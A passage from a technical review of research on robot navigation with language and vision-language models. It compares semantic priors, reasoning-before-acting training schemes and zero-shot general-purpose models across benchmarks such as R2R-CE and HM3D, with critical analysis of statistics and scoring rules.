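The result was different when the goal was a particular object described by its surroundings, such as a bed near a painting and a curtain. In a 50-episode test, VLN-Game succeeded 43.7% of the time and R2F 28.0%. (43.7% of 50 isn't a whole number, so some episodes may be missing.) R2F often stopped at an object with the right things around it in the wrong arrangement. Argenziano and colleagues say a vision-language model typically resolves such cases. The larger model's advantage here is in checking whether an object fits a description, which is a different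 ability from guessing where to search.

### What if the model can see the whole floor plan?

*ReasonNavi* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an overhead map of the whole building before the search begins. The model first picks a room, then a numbered point within it. A conventional planner takes the robot there, and an object detector looks for the goal. Because the planner and detector stay the same, swapping the model tests how much its choice of destination matters. The table gives success rates in per cent for three kinds of goal in HM3D: an object category, a photograph of a particular object, and a written description of such an object.

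| Model choosing the destination | Category | Photograph | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-VL | 41.3 | 22.8 | 17.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Thinking | 55.1 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 55.8 | 40.7 | 37.2 |
| Seed and Gemini, with GPT-5 choosing between them | 57.9 | 47.8 | 38.8 |

The choice of model made a large difference. Gemini-2.5-Pro beat the small Qwen model by 14.5 points on categories and had more than twice Qwen's success rate on descriptions. In AERR-Nav, however, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini or Qwen2.5-VL lowered the success rate by no more than 1.5 points. That system queries the model only occasionally, so a weaker model affects fewer of its decisions.

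However, ReasonNavi tests map reading as well as knowledge of homes, because its map shows the furniture. The prompt instructs the model to look for the object on the map first and to infer a likely room only if it can't find the object. A bed is easy to see from above, so the model may not need to know that beds belong in bedrooms. A stronger model could succeed more often just by reading the map better.

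The way the model gave its answer also mattered. With Seed-1.6-Thinking, the success rate was 12.3% when the model had to state the goal's coordinates directly, 44.5% when it chose from all the numbered points at once, and 55.1% when it chose a room first. As with LFG's votes, the model was far more useful when it chose between a few options.

Even with the whole map, the best version of ReasonNavi succeeded in only 57.9% of category searches. AERR-Nav reached 69.3% without a map in advance and without consultations at doorways. The two systems use different detectors and rules, so their scores aren't precisely comparable. ReasonNavi's obvious weakness is that the robot stops if it reaches the chosen point, turns all the way round and doesn't detect the goal. One wrong guess therefore usually makes the search fail, whereas a frontier-based system would keep exploring.

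### Objects in unusual places

A semantic prior should make the search worse when a home isn't arranged in the usual way. The experiments above don't test this directly, because they simulate searches in scanned buildings with the furniture where it was at the time of the scan. Many of those buildings are also unusually tidy, as Anderson and colleagues noted of Matterport3D, so the benchmark probably favours a prior more than an average home would.

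Shah and colleagues show one simulated search in which the language model's advice was wrong. A system that relied only on the advice failed, while LFG fell back on ordinary exploration and eventually found the goal. One example doesn't establish how often LFG recovers from wrong advice or how much time the robot loses when it does.

The scoring formula suggests the loss could be large. Suppose the microwave in the earlier example is in the bedroom. At the start, the bedroom frontier scores −145, even though it is only 2 m away. Any frontier less than 145 squares (about 7 m) away with no objects nearby scores higher. The robot also goes to the dining table first, and new frontiers that appear within 2 m of the table get the same favourable votes. The prompt lists the objects in each cluster but not the areas the robot has already searched, so it gives the model no basis for changing its answer.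 The robot may return to the bedroom only after it has explored all the better-scoring frontiers.

Researchers could test the language model's contribution directly by moving objects between rooms in simulated houses, leaving the walls, starting points and object labels unchanged. They could then run each search with the language model's votes, with random votes and with distance alone, in both the original and the rearranged houses. Comparing the results from the two sets of houses would show how much a robot loses by trusting the model's expectations about where objects belong when those expectations are wrong.

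## Does reasoning in words before acting make navigation more robust?

Many recent navigation systems write a few sentences about their situation before they move. In the most direct test, writing before every step cut the success rate by two thirds. Training the same model to write such reasoning, but having it navigate without writing any, raised its success rate by 6 points. Other studies found that writing before acting helped, mostly when the model did it rarely or had no navigation training.

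### One model trained in four ways

*Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to follow instructions in R2R-CE. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the current camera image and eight earlier images. It then moves forward 25, 50 or 75 cm, turns 15, 30 or 45 degrees, or stops.

The training data consist of about 320,000 steps from expert routes, each with an explanation written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. That model received the images and the correct action, with instructions to ponder like a human and use phrases such as "let me think". Most explanations are 200 to 300 words long.

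Write $h$ for the instruction and images, $a^*$ for the expert's action and $c^*$ for the explanation. The four versions of the model maximise these quantities, summed over all steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no reasoning:}\quad & \log \pi(a^* \mid h)\\
\text{reasoning first:}\quad & \log \pi(c^* \mid h) + \log \pi(a^* \mid h, c^*)\\
\text{reasoning afterwards:}\quad & \log \pi(a^* \mid h) + \log \pi(c^* \mid h, a^*)\\
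\text{reasoning as a separate task:}\quad & \log \pi(a^* \mid h) + \log \pi(c^* \mid h)
\end{aligned}$$

The last version uses separate prompts for actions and explanations. During navigation the model receives only the action prompt, so it writes no explanation. The table gives results in unseen buildings. Oracle success also counts episodes in which the agent passed the goal without stopping.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Oracle success (%) | SPL (%) | Seconds per step |
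|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.1 | 43.7 | 30.2 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning first | 11.4 | 19.3 | 8.6 | 30.62 |
| Reasoning afterwards | 29.0 | 35.1 | 23.8 | 28.97 |
| Reasoning as a separate task | 41.3 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 1.25 |

Reasoning before acting more than halved the share of episodes in which the agent came near the goal. It also made the agent much slower. A 50-step route would take about 25 minutes with reasoning, compared with one minute without it.

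The 6.2-point gain from the separate task is about four standard errors if the episodes are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because there are few buildings, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

But the gain may have little to do with words. Wang and colleagues also trained the model without explanations to predict its next three actions instead of one, while still executing only the first. Success rose to 41.4%, almost the same as with the explanations. It reached 46.0% when they combined both methods with a third task, reconstructing the instruction from the images. There is no result for this combination without the explanations, so how much the explanations contribute to the final system is unknown.

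### Does the reasoning fail because the agent has left the route?

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to covariate shift in the reasoning. The model learned to explain its steps only on perfect routes, so once it strays, it may describe its surroundings wrongly and then make a wrong move. In one example, the model wrote that it had not yet crossed the room, then moved forward 75 cm when it should have turned right 15 degrees.

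This account does not easily explain why reasoning after acting lowered the success rate by 6 points compared with no reasoning. In that version, the model chooses its action before it writes anything, and its inputs at the next step include earlier images but no earlier text, so the explanations it wrote while navigating cannot have affected its actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that having to explain an action afterwards changes the model's internal state when it chooses the action. If so, the harm came from training and would affect the agent both on and off the route.

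The amount of text might cause such harm. Suppose an action takes 10 tokens (the pieces of words that a model predicts) and an explanation takes 300. If every token counts equally in training, the action makes up 3% of what the model learns to predict. Reducing the weight of the explanation to 0.1 raises the action's share to 25%, and a weight of 0.01 raises it to 77%. When Wang and colleagues tried these two weights, models that reasoned before acting succeeded in 15.9% and 12.2% of episodes, and models that reasoned afterwards succeeded in 30.8% and 29.3%. Neither version came close to 35.1%, so the amount of text explains little of the drop in success.

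Another possible cause is that the larger model had access to the correct action when it wrote the explanations, so its text nearly always points to that action. The navigator can learn to take its action from the text and rely less on the images, much as the driving network in the causal-confusion example learned to brake when the dashboard light came on. In use, the navigator has to write the text itself without being given the correct action, and it may then act on a mistaken explanation.

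On routes of more than 70 steps, both versions that wrote during navigation had success rates close to zero, while the version with reasoning as a separate task did much better. This fits the covariate-shift account, but a constant error rate would also produce a steep decline. Suppose every route takes 40 steps and one serious mistake ruins it. Success rates of 41.3% and 11.4% then correspond to error rates of 2.2% and 5.3% per step. On a 70-step route, the same error rates give success rates of 21% and 2%, even if the reasoning never gets worse. For reasoning afterwards, the same calculation predicts 11%, but the actual rate was close to zero, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the whole decline. The comparison by route length also omits the version without reasoning, the natural baseline.

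A direct test would place the models with and without reasoning at the same points, some on expert routes and others a metre or two away, and compare their next actions with the expert's. If the covariate-shift account is right, the model that reasons first should match the other on the route and do worse only off it. If it also does worse on the route, covariate shift can't be the only cause.

Researchers could also add recovery examples with explanations written for off-route positions. Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the success rates of the direct version before and after this addition, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ those of the version that reasons first. Recovery examples should help both, but the account predicts a larger gain for the one that reasons:

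$$R_1 - R_0 \;>\; D_1 - D_0 .$$

Wang and colleagues trained their final system with added DAgger data and other additional data, and it reached 54.8%. They did not add such data for the version that reasons first.

### Learning to reason, then acting without it

*FANTASYVLN* (Zuo, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea of reasoning only in training. Its 7-billion-parameter model must reach several goals in order in each task. The model learns to act either directly or after reasoning through text, imagined future views, or both. Each imagined view is compressed to just 30 tokens. Training also pushes the actions the model chooses after reasoning to match those it chooses directly. In the final tests, the model acts directly, at about one action per second.

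The tasks are so hard that the full system completed only 2.44% of them, or about 5 of 205, judging by the spacing of the reported scores. The share of individual stages completed is more informative. It was 2.0% for a model trained only to act directly, 11.0% for the full system, and 2.4% for the full system without the matching of actions. The reasoning examples therefore contributed little until the training tied them to the direct actions.

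Zuo and colleagues' results for text contradict their conclusion that acting directly is consistently better than writing out the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of stages completed by models trained on each kind of reasoning.

| Reasoning in training | Reasoning generated before acting | Acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Imagined views | 7.3 | 11.2 |
| Text and imagined views | 8.6 | 11.0 |

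Dropping the reasoning helped only when the reasoning included imagined views. When the reasoning was text alone, the model did slightly better writing it out than skipping it. These models rarely succeed, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

### Reasoning at a few chosen steps

At each step, the 7-billion-parameter model in *VLingNav*'s object-search system first outputs a marker that turns reasoning on or off. When reasoning is on, the model describes the view, breaks down the task, assesses whether it has been there before and chooses its next move. It also writes a short summary, which stays in its memory.

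The same 72-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used generated the training explanations, again with the expert's path as input. The developers collected explanations for about 472,000 of 2.9 million steps and discarded those that were illogical or inconsistent with the expert. They trained the agent first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent failed or stayed stuck for 15 steps, a path planner took over and demonstrated a way out.

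They then compared reasoning schedules on three tasks: searching for unseen categories in HM3D-OVON, following a person among distractors, and finding an object shown in a photograph. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| When the model reasons | Share of steps | Object search | Following a person | Photographed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36.2 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Every 20 steps | 5 | 39.7 | 66.2 | 51.3 |
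| Every 5 steps | 20 | 42.5 | 68.5 | 48.2 |
| Every step | 100 | 25.3 | 59.8 | 19.6 |
| When the model chooses | 2.1 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 60.8 |

Reasoning at every step gave worse results than any other schedule on all three tasks, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found. This was true even with reinforcement learning and demonstrations of recovery, which is some evidence against the covariate-shift account. However, the demonstrations came from a path planner, which supplies movements without explanations, so the model may still have had no practice at reasoning after leaving the route.

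When the model could choose when to reason, it did so about twice in every 100 steps and found 14 percentage points more of the objects than when it never reasoned. Some of that gain probably comes from memory, because a model that never reasons also never writes summaries. In the earlier memory test, removing the written summaries lowered the system's score by about 5 points. If the model still reasoned in that test, reasoning accounts for the remaining 9 or so points.

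When the model reasons also seems to matter. Reasoning every 20 steps more than doubled the amount of reasoning but gained only 3.5 points in object search, and it lowered success with photographed objects. A stricter test would have the model reason equally often but at random moments.

Reinforcement learning also helped, raising the success rate of the version that chose when to reason from 41.5% after imitation alone to 50.1% in searches for unseen categories.

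### Are VISOR's steady scores a benefit of reasoning?

The 3-billion-parameter model in *VISOR* writes its reasoning, then picks one of the labelled points (usually about four) in a panoramic image. A path planner moves the agent there. GPT-4o, again given the correct choice, wrote the explanations used for training. The table compares success rates in per cent on the three HM3D-OVON splits.

| Policy | Seen categories | Synonyms | Unseen categories |
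|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| DAgRL | 41.3 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| Uni-NaVid | 41.3 | 43.9 | 39.5 |
| MTU3D | 55.0 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| VISOR, imitation only | 22.8 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| VISOR, with reinforcement learning | 21.7 | 19.8 | 22.0 |

On unseen categories, VISOR beats the two baselines from 2024 by 3 to 4 points and trails the other two systems by about 18. Its developers acknowledge that it lags behind the best policies, and note that it is small and uses no separate vision modules. They don't report results for a version trained without reasoning, so the steady scores could come from something other than reasoning. For example, VISOR trained on detailed descriptions of objects and never on bare category names, so it may have had a smaller advantage on "seen" categories to begin with.

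The scores varied more on CoIN-Bench, where the agent must find one particular object from a description. VISOR succeeded in 13.2% of episodes with seen categories, 16.1% with synonyms and 9.4% with unseen categories. The developers warn that this benchmark has few episodes.

The model's training also shows that sensible text can accompany useless behaviour. Only 1,698 of the 36,170 training examples end with a decision to stop. After reinforcement learning on these examples, the model almost never stopped, though its explanations remained coherent. The developers had to balance the examples to correct this. Stopping was still a weakness afterwards, as success on unseen categories rose from 22.0% to 28.5% when the simulator ended each search as soon as the agent was within 1 m of the target.

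### Models without navigation training

If models collapse when they reason before acting because they learned to reason only on expert routes, a model that never trained on expert routes should be able to reason before acting without collapsing.

*Learning to Retrieve Navigable Candidates for Efficient Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an unmodified language model, Qwen3-8B, on the original Room-to-Room task with fixed camera positions. The model reads descriptions of the view in eight directions. A small trained component removes the three least promising directions. The prompt also includes three successful routes with similar instructions.

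Turning on the model's extended thinking mode raised success in new buildings from 23.4% to 26.4%, the best result in the study. But it took 537 seconds per route instead of 10, so Gu and colleagues tested it on a random tenth of the episodes, or about 235 in new buildings. The 3-point gain is about one standard error. The ordinary version also writes a brief thought before each move, so the study compares long reasoning with short reasoning. In both modes the agent came within 3 m of the goal at some point on about 44% of routes, which suggests any benefit came from stopping in the right place.

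In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. They tested two existing designs for navigation agents, one that keeps a text record of its journey and one that keeps a map-like record, each with and without written reasoning. They compared these with their own structured agent, which uses the same model but leaves most decisions to a program. Some instructions described the route and others only the destination. The table shows the percentage success and oracle success rates when agents were limited to 30 steps.

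| Agent | Route described: success | Route described: oracle success | Destination only: success | Destination only: oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text record | 16.0 | 56.9 | 31.0 | 71.5 |
| Text record, with reasoning | 26.3 | 54.0 | 45.4 | 67.0 |
| Map-like record | 10.9 | 58.2 | 35.6 | 79.1 |
| Map-like record, with reasoning | 27.1 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 56.0 |
| Structured agent | 36.2 | 55.7 | 51.6 | 71.0 |

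In all four comparisons, written reasoning raised the success rate, by 4 to 16 percentage points, but the agent came near the goal less often. The agents without reasoning rarely stopped, and used up all their steps in 71% to 80% of episodes, compared with 28% to 48% for the agents with reasoning. Reasoning therefore helped these agents more with stopping than with finding the way. Li and colleagues caution that the agents without reasoning behaved differently from their published description, so the comparisons may overstate the benefit of reasoning.

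The structured agent prompts the model to rate, from 0 to 4, how likely the goal is to lie in each of 12 directions, and to vote on whether to stop. A program adds the ratings to a map and chooses the next move. It accepts a vote to stop only if the ratings at the current position are nearly the best so far. Otherwise the agent continues, and returns to the position with the best ratings when its steps are about to run out.

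This agent beat the best reasoning agent by 9 points when the instructions described the route and by 6 when they gave only the destination. The 6-point advantage is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 12.9 points. The agents also differ in their maps and in how they stop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Stopping mattered most. With a limit of 40 steps, the structured agent succeeded on 42.1% of the described routes. A version that never stopped passed within 3 m of the goal on 77% of them but ended within that distance on only 21%.

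The structured agent uses written reasoning only to decide which unexplored area a described route leads to. Its answers were close to random. When the options were ranked by their true distance from the goal, the model's typical choice was 44% to 48% of the way down the list, compared with an average of 50% for random choices. The model often ran out of tokens before it answered. Doubling its token limit raised the share of steps with an answer from 49% to 76%, but success fell from 42.1% to 31.9%. This drop is larger than the usual variation between runs of the same agent, which is up to 7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent had done better with the lower limit because the model gave it bad advice less often.

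### What could explain the disagreement?

The table sorts the studies by the features most likely to matter. The effect is the percentage-point change in success rate when the model reasons before acting.

| Study | Parameters (billions) | Source of the reasoning | Navigation training | Effect of reasoning before acting | Does the test isolate reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | Larger model that knew the correct action | Imitation | −23.7 | Yes |
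| *VLingNav* | 7 | Same larger model, given the expert's path | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | −10.9 at every step; +13.9 at chosen steps (object search) | Partly. Reasoning also produces the memory notes. |
| *VISOR* | 3 | GPT-4o, given the correct choice | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Unknown | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | 7 | Larger model, Qwen-VL-Max | Imitation | +2.2 for text (stages completed) | Yes, but the model rarely succeeds. |
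| Gu and colleagues | 8 | The navigating model itself | None for the language model | +3.0 | Partly. Both versions write something, and the sample is small. |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | The navigating model itself | None | +4.4 to +16.2 | Mostly, but the versions without reasoning rarely stop. |

Model size alone cannot explain the pattern. The largest loss and one of the gains come from 8-billion-parameter models, and the 4-billion-parameter model also gained from reasoning. All six models are small by current standards, though, and a much larger one might write more accurate descriptions. Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment at several sizes would show whether the loss shrinks as models get larger.

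The source of the explanations is a more likely factor, but it can't fully account for the results either. The same larger model wrote the explanations used in both the case with a 24-point loss and the one with a 14-point gain, and it had access to the expert's actions both times. VLingNav filtered the model's output more strictly. To measure the effect of access to the expert's actions, researchers could have the larger model write its explanations before it is given the correct action, keep only those that reach that action, and retrain the navigator on them.

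The effect of the training method is also hard to separate from the effects of other factors. Wang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on models that already reasoned before or after acting, but those models succeeded so rarely that they learned very little in hundreds of training steps. VLingNav improved with reinforcement learning, but reasoning at every step still hurt it. Comparing reasoning schedules before and after reinforcement learning would show whether this training changes how much reasoning helps or just improves the policy overall.

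Reasoning frequency fits the trained systems' results better. The two large losses occurred when a model wrote text before every small movement, and writing less often gives the model fewer chances to make a ruinous mistake. Frequency can't account for everything, however, because reasoning helped the untrained agents even though they reasoned at every move. Their moves are longer, so they make fewer decisions per route. Without reasoning, they also had an obvious problem with stopping, which reasoning could reduce.

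Accurate text may make frequent reasoning safer. *GROUNDING VLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.9% success on R2R-CE for a model that reasons before every decision. For its training data, programs worked out the agent's past movement, its progress and its next target, and a larger model then put these facts into words. The text gives each important object's position in the image, and a planner carries out the movements between decisions. A model can therefore reason before every decision and still navigate well, but this result doesn't show how much of its success is due to the reasoning.

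Researchers could test whether the content of the text matters by replacing it during navigation with an explanation from a different moment, or with meaningless text of the same length, while leaving the images unchanged. If the model's actions stay the same, it isn't using the explanation. If it navigates better with an accurate explanation and worse with a false one, the quality of the text is what needs to improve.

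Most of these studies measure success in unfamiliar places but not how much worse the policy does there than in familiar ones. Wang and colleagues report results for their four versions only in unseen buildings, and VLingNav reports scores for its schedules only on unseen categories in object search. Gu and colleagues tested both settings and found that thinking raised success by 4.1 points in seen buildings and 3.0 points in unseen ones. The samples were small, but reasoning did not appear to help more in unfamiliar buildings than in familiar ones.

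## Can general-purpose models navigate unfamiliar buildings without navigation training?

With only one camera and no navigation training, the strongest general-purpose models now follow written directions through new buildings about as well as the best policies trained for the task. Success varies widely between models given identical tools, with one reaching the goal in 38% of episodes and another in 83%. These models differ in visual recognition, memory and spatial judgement as well as in reasoning, so the gap doesn't show how much reasoning contributes.

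### One camera and four actions

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models two tools. One returns the current image from a forward-facing camera. The other carries out a list of up to 50 of R2R-CE's usual moves, which are stepping forward, turning left or right, and stopping. A short briefing gives the model its route instruction, a limit of 500 moves, and the rule for success. The model receives no map, depth reading or position, and no signal when it hits something. It decides when to look, how far to move before looking again, and when to stop.

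Each model was tested on 100 episodes from each of six benchmarks. Two involve following instructions, three involve searching for objects, and the sixth, HM-EQA, involves exploring a home to answer a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of successes or correct answers for six of the models. The models' R2R-CE figures are averages of three runs.

| | R2R-CE | RxR-CE | Object search, HM3D version 1 | Object search, HM3D version 2 | Object search, Matterport3D | HM-EQA |
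|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.0 | 29 | 53 | 68 | 41 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 42 | 61 | 65 | 46 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 62 | 69 | 84 | 60 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 89 | 81 | 91 | 66 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 74 | 80 | 88 | 69 | 81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 79 | 78 | 87 | 63 | 79 |
| Best published system listed | 77.4 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 58.9 | 77 |
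| One human tester | 94 | 83 | 85 | 89 | 71 | 87 |

The trained policy *Robostral Navigate* scored 77.4% on R2R-CE. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.6 points higher, but 11 points below the human tester.

### How reliable is the lead over trained policies?

If a model succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

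A success rate of 83% over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 76% and 90%. *Robostral Navigate*'s result covers all 1,839 episodes of the unseen split and has a standard error of about 1 point. The 5.6-point lead is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. Running the same 100 episodes three times reduces the random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from which episodes were sampled.

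Other teams have obtained similar results on R2R-CE. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, ran GPT-6 Astra three times on the same 100 episodes from ten buildings and also averaged 75.7%. One member of that team worked on both studies. *NavHarness* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.0%. On RxR-CE, however, it reports 76.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 28% for GPT-5.6, while Zhou and colleagues got 89% and 53%. RxR-CE has no agreed 100-episode sample, so the two teams probably used different episodes. The 25-point difference for GPT-5.6 is too large for sampling error alone, so their settings probably differed too.

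The R2R-CE sample doesn't seem to be easier than the full split. *AgenticNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran several trained policies on the sample, and three did worse than their published results on the full split. StreamVLN succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 56.9% on the full split, NaVILA in 49%, compared with 54.0%, and AwareVLN in 63%, compared with 65.4%. The best trained policy, LightNav-0, reached 67%, 16 points below Claude Fable 5.1. *Robostral Navigate* wasn't in the test, and its published score benefited from the simulator's path-finding program, whereas the general-purpose models had to steer around the furniture themselves.

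*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. It tested GPT-6 Astra and several trained policies on the same 50 episodes from each of four benchmarks, with the same scoring rules and move limit. On R2R-CE, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39 episodes, SPAN-Nav in 35 and LightNav-0 in 29. The four-episode lead over SPAN-Nav could easily be chance. On RxR-CE, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 46 episodes and the best trained policies in 36. In object search, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 41 episodes on HM3D, compared with 33 for LightNav-0, and in 28 on Matterport3D, compared with 10.

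The test probably understates what trained policies can do. LightNav-0 and Uni-NaVid had to use GPT-6 Astra's camera settings instead of their own, and Uni-NaVid scored only 30% on R2R-CE, compared with its published 47%. A general-purpose model may cope better with an unfamiliar camera, which would be a real advantage, but a different one from being good at navigating houses.

The object-search leads in Zhou and colleagues' own table are less informative because the team relaxed the rule for success. The benchmark marks viewpoints near each goal object, and the original scoring program requires the agent to stop within 0.1 m of one, but Zhou and colleagues allow 1 m. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which human volunteers succeeded under different rules, with one volunteer for each set of episodes. The last column also counts stops farther away as successes if the object appeared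 in one of the last three images.

| Episodes | Within 0.1 m | Within 0.25 m | Within 1 m | Within 1 m, or object in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D version 1 | 43 | 79 | 85 | 97 |
| HM3D version 2 | 55 | 77 | 89 | 93 |
| Matterport3D | 29 | 64 | 71 | 85 |

Relaxing the rule from 0.1 m to 1 m raised the volunteers' scores by 34 to 42 points. The best general-purpose models lead the published systems by 2, 8 and 10 points, so the rule change could account for the whole lead. The volunteers believed they had succeeded in more than 95% of episodes.

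### Might the models have seen the benchmark?

The scans and the unseen split's routes are public, and the companies that make these models don't disclose all their training data. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether the models were trained on the benchmarks, so "zero-shot" describes only how they used the models. Dai and colleagues make the same point about GPT-6 Astra. A test with hidden answers would help, but according to *PoseVLN* (2026), the official R2R-CE test server closed in January 2026 and its goals have never been published. The organisers now recommend the unseen split, but its buildings were "unseen" only for policies known to have trained on the standard training buildings.

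Without knowing which buildings these models trained on, nobody can calculate their generalisation gap.

General-purpose models have also followed routes in laboratories, offices and outdoor spaces that aren't part of any benchmark, so memorised routes can't explain all of their success. Those trials don't measure how much prior exposure raises the benchmark scores. Researchers could measure this by mirroring the scans and swapping "left" and "right" in the instructions. A model that relies on remembered routes would then turn the wrong way, while one that relies on its current view should do about as well as before.

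### What do waypoints and fixed workflows change?

Zhou and colleagues also changed how the models act. In one test, a trained program proposes up to five nearby places to walk to, called waypoints, and the model picks one instead of specifying each turn and step. In another, the model works inside SmartWay or O2C-Nav, two existing systems that also use waypoints but follow a fixed sequence of operations, which determines when to query the model and what to do with its answer. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the same 100 R2R-CE episodes.

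| Model | Own moves | Waypoints only | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 43 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 67 | 49 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 69 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | not tested | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 65 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 81 | 62 | 62 |

Waypoints raised the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model by 38 points. The program that proposes them uses only depth readings, so it can't have supplied knowledge of what rooms contain. The small model could evidently interpret the instructions well enough to choose a sensible direction, but couldn't turn that choice into a long series of small movements. The waypoint version also shows the model four views instead of one, which may account for some of the gain.

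Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) found a similar effect with Qwen3-VL-8B in *C²Nav*. Their program computes the geometry, leaving the model only to compare options, and the system succeeded in 31% of the same episodes. Success fell to 12% when the model had to answer spatial questions with quantities instead of comparisons. With GPT-5.5, the system succeeded in 44% of episodes, about the same as when GPT-5.5 chose its own moves in Zhou and colleagues' test.

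Waypoints made almost no difference for the strongest models, presumably because these models can already steer. The fixed workflows lowered the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 13 to 21 points. Waypoints are unlikely to be the reason, since both models did well with them when they could decide what to do next. GPT-5.5 did slightly better in SmartWay than with its own moves, but 18 points worse than with waypoints alone. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each did 19 points worse in SmartWay than with waypoints alone. The fixed sequence may therefore hurt weaker models about as much as strong ones, with the benefit of waypoints masking the loss. SmartWay also uses different prompts and images, which could explain part of the drop.

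*AgenticNav* supports the idea that strong models benefit from making their own decisions. Its model chooses where to walk by pointing to a spot in the image, and it can check the distance to any point or retrieve an earlier view. When Li and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, success rose from 58% to 76%. The same change added only 2 percentage points in SmartWay.

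Optional tools also helped Claude Opus 5.5. Its success rate rose from 82.3% to 85.7% when it could choose between waypoints and its own moves, and to 88.0% when it could also consult a map and position estimate computed from colour and depth images. The software that runs the model mattered less. With a very simple open-source program in place of the companies' own, Fable 5.1 scored 84%, Opus 5.5 80% and GPT-6 Astra 79%.

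### Does more reasoning help?

Zhou and colleagues varied how much some of the models reasoned, using settings that the companies provide. They ran the GPT models with both OpenAI's software and the simple open-source program, so those models appear twice in the table. The last row comes from Dai and colleagues. All figures are R2R-CE success rates in per cent.

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort |
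|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's software | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's software | 56 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5, simple program | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6, simple program | 60 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 81.3 |

Success rose in seven of the nine comparisons and fell in two. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the higher-effort figures in the first eight rows come from single runs. Even Fable 5's 10-point gain is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The GPT-6 Astra result is firmer because Dai and colleagues ran each setting three times on the same tasks. Its gain of almost 6 points is more than three times the standard error from run-to-run variation, though it might differ on other routes.

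More reasoning effort probably helps the better models somewhat. But Zhou and colleagues never turned reasoning off, so their tests only compare some reasoning with more and don't measure its total contribution. Higher effort may also lead a model to look around more often or examine an image more closely, which would improve perception as well as planning.

The amount of hidden reasoning doesn't explain why some models beat others. GPT-6 Astra averaged 8 reasoning tokens per decision and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 27, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 346 and succeeded in only 45% of episodes. Companies count these tokens differently, and most decisions also came with a visible sentence of explanation. Still, the best navigators wrote far less before each move than the small trained model whose success rate collapsed when it wrote 200 to 300 words of reasoning at every step.

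Written reasons can also be useful as memory. *AgenticNav* keeps the model's stated reasons for its last six moves in the prompt. Removing them lowered success from 76% to 63%, and replacing them with a record of which parts of the instruction were complete gave only 64%. Li and colleagues suspect that a wrong entry in such a record keeps misleading the model. Removing the tool that measures distances lowered success from 76% to 60%. Without the tool, the agent still came within 3 m of the goal in 76% of episodes, compared with 78% for the full system, so most of the loss came from stopping in the wrong place.

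None of these experiments separates reasoning from perception and general ability. To do that, researchers could give each model a correct description of every view, as Liu and colleagues did for a small trained policy, and vary its reasoning effort from none to the maximum. If the differences between models nearly disappeared, they would be mostly due to perception. If the gains from higher effort remained, they would be better evidence for reasoning.

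### How do the strongest models fail?

Claude Opus 5.5 failed in 18 of 100 R2R-CE episodes in the run that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely. In seven of them it chose the wrong object or doorway, in five it followed roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place, in four it searched farther and farther away, and in two it got stuck because of the scan's geometry. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 made these diagnoses from the logs and images, and no person checked them independently.

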